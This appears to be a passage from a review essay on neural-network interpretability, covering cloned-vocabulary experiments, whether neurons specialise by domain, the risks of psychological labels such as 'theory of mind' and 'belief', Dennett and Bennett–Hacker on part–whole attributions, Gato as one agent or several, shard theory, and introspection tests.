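Armstrong and colleagues inferred the role of training text from finished models, without changing the text and retraining. *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation* (2024) describes a suitable technique for such an experiment, called cloned languages, which gives a model a second copy of its vocabulary. The same sentence can then be written with either copy, and the two versions have identical grammar and meaning but share no tokens.

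*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) used two copies of English with separate tokens and found that this difference alone was enough to compartmentalise what the model learned. *Alignment without Transfer* (2026) changed how the vocabulary was allocated between languages. A fairer allocation generally increased the overlap between the neurons the model uses for the same fact in different languages, although the effect was weak for Chinese. Both results support the idea that separable text can cause separation, but they do not show that it is necessary for separation.

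Researchers could test that by training a model on ordinary text, sums and questions about people's feelings, randomly assigning half the documents of each kind to the cloned vocabulary. They would then use minimal pairs and ablation to find which neurons each task depends on in each vocabulary.

| Cause of specialisation | Sums in the two vocabularies | Sums and feelings in one vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
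| Separable text | Different neurons | Same neurons |
| Different operations | Same neurons | Different neurons |
| Both | Different neurons | Different neurons |

The comparison should focus on the middle layers, because the first and last layers have to handle the two sets of tokens separately anyway. The model would have to do both tasks well, and the result should hold over several training runs.

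An experiment on one existing model could show how much of the disagreement comes from measurement. Using the same questions throughout, researchers could select one set of neurons by average activity and another of equal size by attribution on minimal pairs, then ablate both sets in the same way. If only attribution found domain-specific neurons, the selection method would explain the difference, since the model and its training text would be the same for both sets.

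## What are the risks of describing these networks in terms made for minds?

Whether a study finds domain-specific neurons depends partly on how it selects and ablates neurons, but the names researchers give their findings seldom reflect this. Many of these names, such as "theory of mind", "language network" and "aphasia", come from psychology and neuroscience. They are convenient because readers already know what they mean in people, but that familiarity may also lead readers to assume things about a network that nobody has measured.

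### Names that claim more than the test

AI researchers had this problem long before large neural networks existed. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, mocked the habit of naming parts of a program after the abilities the programmer hopes they will have. He called such names wishful mnemonics, and Envisioning's *Wishful Mnemonics* gives UNDERSTAND, GOAL, BELIEVE and KNOW as typical examples. A programmer who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what the program was supposed to demonstrate. McDermott suggested calling the loop G0034 instead, and then trying to convince people that it understands anything.

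Some terms made for minds have become standard names for parts of neural networks. Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025) point out in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* that "attention" is a misleading name for an operation in transformers that is closer to kernel smoothing, a statistical technique. "Module" can also mislead, because readers who know Fodor's definition may assume that a module works in isolation from the rest of the network.

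Only two of the nine tasks in Han and colleagues' social reasoning results concern beliefs and goals. Three are about emotions, two about social relations and interactions, and two about norms. Summarising the results as the discovery of "theory-of-mind neurons" would be misleading, because the name suggests neurons that represent what other people believe.

"Neurons whose ablation lowers accuracy on nine social tasks" is a better description, but it still suggests a single set of neurons. Han and colleagues selected a separate set for each task, and on average two sets shared only about 16% of their neurons.

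A label can also make a probe's result sound like a discovery about a model's motives. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) showed that a probe could often predict from a model's activations whether a statement was true. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) explains that philosophers usually define lying as asserting something that one doesn't believe. The probe didn't show that the model had beliefs or made assertions.

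The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann objected that probes said to detect a model's beliefs often failed on new kinds of statement. They also argued that information inside a system counts as a belief only if the system uses it appropriately. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then assembled better test data and intervened on the model to see whether the information affected its answers. Calling the information a "belief" overstated the original result, but it also helped researchers work out which experiments were missing.

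The best reply to McDermott is that a psychological label can be useful if researchers treat it as a hypothesis. A name like G0034 makes no unsupported claims, but it doesn't suggest any experiments either. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish a part's causal relevance from its causal role. Ablation can show that a part matters, but several accounts of what it does may fit the same result. They recommend stating the operation that the part supposedly performs and working out what should change, and what should stay the same, if the account is right.

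In the story where Mia moves Tom's keys while he is out, a researcher could test whether a set of neurons represents Tom's belief by replacing their activations with those from a version in which Tom watches her move the keys. If the neurons do represent his belief, the model should then give a different answer about where Tom will look, but the same answer about where the keys are. Replacing the activations of neurons that only represent the keys' location should change neither answer, because the keys end up in the same place in both versions. If a set of neurons passed this test on many stories, it would be much more reasonable to say that they represent beliefs.

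### Ascribing to a part what belongs to the whole

Even if a psychological description fit a model as a whole, it might not fit the model's parts. The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker made this argument about brains in 2003. They accused neuroscientists of the mereological fallacy, the mistake of attributing to a part what makes sense only for the whole. On their view, a person thinks, remembers and decides, and the brain makes this possible but does none of these things.

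Bennett and Hacker (2006), in *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle*, argue that a person has beliefs although the parts of her brain do not, just as an aeroplane flies although its engines do not. Their point rests on how we decide whether someone believes something. It doesn't require minds to be mysterious, since flying is entirely mechanical. If a child sees the cat run under the sofa and goes to look for it there, her behaviour is a reason to say she believes it is there. A piece of her brain can't look under a sofa or do anything else that would count as showing a belief. They make an exception for sensations, since a leg can hurt.

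Bennett and Hacker would reject the sentence "Layer 5 knows which game it is" whether or not the language model as a whole has beliefs. The mereological objection, that the sentence ascribes a property of the whole to a part, applies only if the model does have beliefs. Bennett and Hacker think that computers don't literally know or believe anything, so they regard psychological descriptions of a computer as mistaken, but not as mereological fallacies.

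The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whom Bennett and Hacker criticised, defended psychological descriptions of parts of the brain. Hornsby (2000), in *Personal and sub-personal*, quotes his 1969 distinction between explanations of "people and their sensations and activities" and explanations at the "sub-personal level" of brains and nervous systems. Dennett (2007) responded to Bennett and Hacker in *Philosophy as Naive Anthropology*. In the passages they quote, he agrees that no part of a brain has full beliefs, but argues that some parts do things similar enough to guessing and deciding to justify extending those words to them. In his example, a part of the brain can "sort of believe" that there is an open door ahead, just as a young child can sort of believe that her father is a doctor.

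Bennett and Hacker reply that the child shows at least some of the usual signs of belief, such as pointing to her father's office when someone asks where the doctor is, while a part of a brain shows none. They also object that nobody has explained what follows from "sort of" believing something, so it is unclear what saying that something "sort of" believes could explain.

Dennett has a better defence, based on how explanations progress. *Homunculi, the mereological fallacy and crypto-dualism* (Balderas Rosas, 2014) describes his method of dividing an ability among homunculi, or imaginary little people, each with a simpler job than the whole system. The researcher keeps dividing these jobs until a simple mechanism can do each one. If a homunculus has the same ability as the whole system, the ability remains unexplained, because that homunculus would need another one inside it.

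The adder in Llama is a good example of Dennett's method. Converting a month to a number, adding to it and converting the sum back are each simpler than answering a question about months, and researchers have traced much of the addition to 28 neurons. The words "adding" and "converting" are harmless because the explanation then replaces them with operations on activations. By contrast, saying that "the theory-of-mind neurons work out what Tom believes" gives a part of the network the same ability the researchers wanted to explain.

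According to Balderas Rosas, Bennett and Hacker allow psychological words to describe parts when the use is derivative, analogical or figurative, or when the word has a different meaning. A researcher could therefore write that a layer "knows" the game, after defining "knows" to mean that a probe can read the game from the layer and that changing this signal changes the moves. Other philosophers reject the objection altogether. The book chapter *The Nonsense View* argues that Bennett and Hacker's criticism fails by their own standards.

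### Human categories in the analysis

Han and colleagues chose their tasks to match four networks in the human brain. Comparing these four domains can show how well human categories fit a model, but it can't reveal a better set of categories that nobody thought to include.

Their clustering analysis partly addresses this worry, because the algorithm largely recovered the four domains without their labels. But the researchers had chosen the tasks with those domains in mind, and they compared four clusters with four domains.

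The choice of tasks can produce clear clusters even if the underlying organisation has no boundaries. For example, tasks might lie along a line from 0 to 10, with an overlap of 18% between neighbouring tasks that falls by 2 percentage points with each further step. A researcher who tests only tasks 0, 1, 2, 8, 9 and 10 will find overlaps of 16 to 18% within each end of the line and at most 8% between the ends. Any reasonable clustering algorithm will find two groups, although the untested tasks from 3 to 7 would have filled the gap.

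Two of Han and colleagues' results make this explanation less likely for their four domains. GPT-2 didn't separate the three kinds of reasoning on the same tasks, so the choice of tasks doesn't produce the four groups in every network. The language models also used overlapping neurons for code and arithmetic. The human categories predict this overlap, because people understand computer code mainly with the brain network that also handles mathematics, whereas someone sorting the tasks by appearance might have grouped code with language.

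However, a researcher who had never heard of the brain networks might also group code with arithmetic, because both involve applying exact rules to symbols. To test whether the brain provides the better categories, researchers would need tasks that the two ways of sorting group differently, and tasks that fall between domains, such as a physical problem that requires a calculation. Han and colleagues also suggest using a model's neurons to predict which brain network a new task will engage, then scanning people while they do the task.

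Using human categories is less risky when the analysis can show that they don't fit. Speech specialists labelled answers from language models that Roll and colleagues had damaged, and none fitted a classical aphasia syndrome. The Cinderella study searched for damage that would produce a chosen syndrome. It often succeeded, but the syndrome almost never carried over to other questions. The categories therefore seemed to fit much better when researchers searched for them.

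One could also reply that there is no single correct way to divide a network. Williams and colleagues argue that biologists study mechanisms at many levels, from molecules to ecosystems, and choose the level that suits what they want to explain. Similarly, the four domains could be useful for comparing models with brains, while other categories might be better for predicting a model's mistakes. This defends the use of human categories well, but it also weakens the claim that a model's own organisation "mirrors" the brain's, since the same model, divided differently, might resemble the brain less.

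### From two similar systems to a general law

Han and colleagues conclude that modularity "may be a fundamental property of intelligent systems". Their argument has four steps:

- Nearly every healthy human brain has separate networks for language and for several kinds of reasoning.
- Large language models develop a similar division.
- Brains and language models came about through very different processes.
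- When similar traits arise independently in systems that face similar problems, the problems themselves probably favour those traits.

Bats and birds evolved wings separately, which suggests that wings are a good solution to the problem of flying and not just an accident of one animal's history. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path as the human brain* (2025) applies this comparison from evolutionary biology to similarities between the activity of language models and brains. In *Using artificial neural networks to ask ‘why’ questions of minds and brains*, Kanwisher, Khosla and Dobs (2023) propose a more general version of the method, in which researchers train a network for a task that people do and ask under what conditions it comes to resemble the brain.

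Han and colleagues use the comparison to assess an older explanation, that brains have specialised parts because using only a few neurons for each task saves energy. The brain accounts for about 20% of the body's energy use. Training doesn't penalise a language model for having many active neurons, yet specialised neurons still develop. This is good evidence that a network doesn't need to save energy to develop specialised parts.

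Han and colleagues suggest that interference better explains the specialisation. To predict the next word near the end of a detective novel, a model may have to eliminate suspects, work out their motives and consider the path of a bullet, all while parsing the sentences. Separate neurons would keep these computations from disrupting one another. This is plausible, but they didn't vary the amount of interference to see whether specialisation changed with it.

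The argument's main weakness is its claim that the two cases are independent. Language models learn from text that people wrote, whereas bats didn't learn to fly by copying birds. If the organisation of human brains affects what people write, a model could acquire some of that organisation from the text, which would partly explain its resemblance to brains.

Some features of human thought seem to leave traces in text. Janik (2023), in *Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models*, gave a model with 6 billion weights lists of facts such as "Paul has a guitar", followed by unrelated text, and tested which facts it could complete. Like people who memorise lists of words, the model did best on the first and last items. New facts also disrupted its recall more than meaningless repetition did, and repeating the list helped more after a gap than without one.

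Janik considers whether the architecture resembles human memory or whether people write in ways that suit their own memories and the model learns these patterns. He favours the second explanation. In another family, only some models showed the advantage for the last items, and it was more consistent in earlier versions, which had a different training procedure. This suggests that the architecture alone doesn't determine this advantage, but it doesn't show that human memory is the source.

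Lupyan and colleagues give a broader reason to doubt independence. A language's vocabulary contains thousands of concepts that people developed over many generations, such as exact numbers. A model that learns to predict text also learns these concepts, and with them a human way of dividing up the world. The separation between social, physical and mathematical reasoning could partly reflect this division.

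They also argue that separate parts in a trained system don't show that the abilities developed separately. Deaf children who grow up without a sign language have difficulty with theory of mind, but adults who lose their language through a stroke usually don't. Language may help people acquire an ability that later works without it. Similarly, a language model could have separate neurons for social reasoning even if it learned that reasoning entirely through language.

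The objection weakens the argument more if language models are more likely to inherit modularity from human text. To illustrate with invented numbers, a modular language model might be 90% likely if modularity is a general principle, and 30% likely if it isn't and the cases are independent. Someone who began with even odds on the principle should then become 75% confident in it after finding modularity in a model. If human text raises the 30% to 70%, the same finding should raise their confidence only to about 56%. The lack of independence therefore weakens the evidence but doesn't make it worthless.

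The similarity among the six models adds less support than six independent cases would, because all six are transformers and probably learned from much of the same text.

The best reply to the objection is that text doesn't specify which neurons a model should use. A network could produce the same sentences with neurons that serve every domain, so something about training must explain why the neurons specialise. Specialised neurons also appear in networks that learn no human text, such as the recurrent networks trained on 20 simple tasks. But changing the activation function in those networks often made most of the clusters disappear without harming performance. A network can therefore do many tasks well without specialised neurons, and if modularity is a general principle, it must depend on conditions that nobody has fully identified.

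### One agent or several

A network that does many different things also raises the question of how many agents it contains. In 2022 DeepMind introduced Gato, a transformer it called a generalist agent. Gato had about 1.2 billion weights and could use the same weights to play video games, describe images, hold a conversation and control a robot arm.

A sceptic could argue that Gato is several agents that happen to share a network. A hundred million weights are enough to do well in many of its domains, so it could use a separate tenth of its weights for each of ten domains. In that case, training one network would have achieved little more than training ten small ones.

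Whether Gato is "a general agent" is hard to settle without defining the term, but the question can be split into more specific ones that can be tested. Does the network recognise which task it has to do? Does training on one task help with others? Do some neurons serve several tasks? Can the network learn a new task quickly? One might expect the answer for Gato to be yes, to some extent, for the first three questions and no for the last, but these expectations still need to be tested.

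| Test | If there are several agents | If there is one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate the part that matters most for one domain | Other domains are unaffected | Other domains may suffer too |
| Continue training on one domain | Other domains hardly change | Other domains improve or get worse |
| Give the network a fact in one domain that matters in another | It ignores the fact in the second domain | It uses the fact in the second domain |
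| Compare its choices across domains | They show unrelated goals | They show common goals |

The first two tests concern how much the domains share, which doesn't determine the number of agents. The human brain has separable networks for language and mathematics, but we still count a person as one agent, and two computer programs can use the same code library and still be two programs. The last two tests are more relevant, because we usually regard someone as a single agent when they use what they know to pursue a consistent set of goals. By these tests, the transformer trained on two versions of Othello is hard to classify, because it represents the board in largely the same way for both games but has no goals beyond predicting legal moves.

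Shard theory makes a similar claim about networks that learn from rewards. According to *An ML interpretation of Shard Theory*, a "shard" is a relatively independent subnetwork that produces a previously rewarded behaviour. A shard activates to the extent that the current situation resembles those in which its behaviour was rewarded, and the active shards then "compete" to determine what the network does.

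"Compete" suggests a contest between small agents, but it has a simple mathematical meaning. Suppose one subnetwork gives "go left" a score of 2 and another gives "go right" a score of 1. A common way to convert scores into probabilities is

P(left) = e² / (e² + e¹) ≈ 0.73

If removing the second subnetwork lowers the score for "go right" to 0, the probability of going left rises to about 0.88. Each subnetwork affects the other's behaviour because the probabilities must add up to 1, but neither needs to represent the other or want anything.

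*An ML interpretation of Shard Theory* contrasts shards with "one big circuit", in which every reward changes the whole network slightly and no behaviour has its own part. Ablation can help distinguish them. If shards exist, removing one should eliminate its behaviour and leave the others intact, apart from a shift in probabilities. In one big circuit, any damage large enough to eliminate one behaviour should also disrupt many others.

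The post describes the existing evidence as mixed. The features in one well-studied image classifier depend on one another in complicated ways, while researchers have found circuits in language models that are more independent. The post's author knew of almost no studies of larger networks trained with rewards, the kind the theory is about.

### The case for mind-like terms

Dennett's work also suggests a different way to decide whether something is an agent. Taking the intentional stance towards a system means treating it as if it had beliefs and desires, assuming that it acts rationally, and predicting what it will do. People use this method when they expect a chess program to take an undefended queen, which they can do without knowing anything about its code.

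Dennett judges descriptions in terms of beliefs and goals by how well they predict behaviour. In a passage quoted in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), he writes that some computers "undeniably are intentional systems", whether or not they can be conscious or have thoughts. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* applies this to AI safety, and recommends debating how much sense it makes to treat a system as an agent instead of whether it is one. For Gato, the question is whether a single set of beliefs and goals would predict its behaviour across domains better than a separate description for each domain. If it wouldn't, calling Gato one agent doesn't improve our predictions.

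The intentional stance can also guide experiments. The statement "the model expects Tom to look where he left his keys" summarises many possible answers in a few words. Simpler descriptions, such as "the model names the first place mentioned in the story", might fit the same answers. A researcher can compare the two by writing stories in which the first place mentioned isn't where Tom left his keys. If the psychological description predicts the answers better, it is useful whatever is happening inside the model.

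But the stance describes the behaviour of a whole system, so its success doesn't show that any part of the system has beliefs. People can also adopt it too easily. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) discuss the ELIZA effect, people's tendency to see understanding in a program that merely produces the right kind of language. They point out that a more fluent model may strengthen this effect without giving people better reasons to think it understands. They recommend describing the specific capacities a system has demonstrated.

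Research on introspection shows how a psychological concept can improve experiments. Williams and colleagues recount that early studies asked models about themselves and measured only whether the answers were accurate. Philosophers objected that a model might infer the right answer from what it had learned about similar systems, as an outside observer could. Introspection in the usual sense requires more direct access.

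The word "introspection" was too vague for the early studies, but trying to make it precise led to two distinctions that researchers could test. A stricter test required a model to predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on the first model's outputs. Later, a researcher at Anthropic inserted a signal into a model's activity and tested whether the model could report it. The philosophers Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald then distinguished noticing that something has changed from knowing what the inserted signal represents, and concluded that the results supported only the claim that the model noticed a change.

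### Three claims restated

A psychological term causes less confusion if the reader also learns which part of the network the researchers studied, what they did to it, and what happened. The table gives these details for three claims that someone might make about results from earlier sections.

| Loaded claim | Part | Test | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Language models have theory-of-mind neurons" | The 0.1% of neurons with the highest attribution scores for one social task, selected separately for each of nine tasks | Patch them while the model does a different task | Accuracy falls by an average of 7.9 points on other social tasks and 2.0 points on tasks in other domains |
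| "The network knows which game it is playing" | A direction in the activations of layer 5, in a transformer trained on Classic Othello and NoMidFlip | Add the direction during sequences that are legal in both games | Moves that fit NoMidFlip become more likely |
| "Llama has a number sense" | 28 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B | Set them to zero | Accuracy on ordinary addition falls from 95% to 24% |

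The restated claims also show that only the experiments on social tasks and addition test whether a model depends on the part, because the Othello experiment adds a signal instead of removing one.
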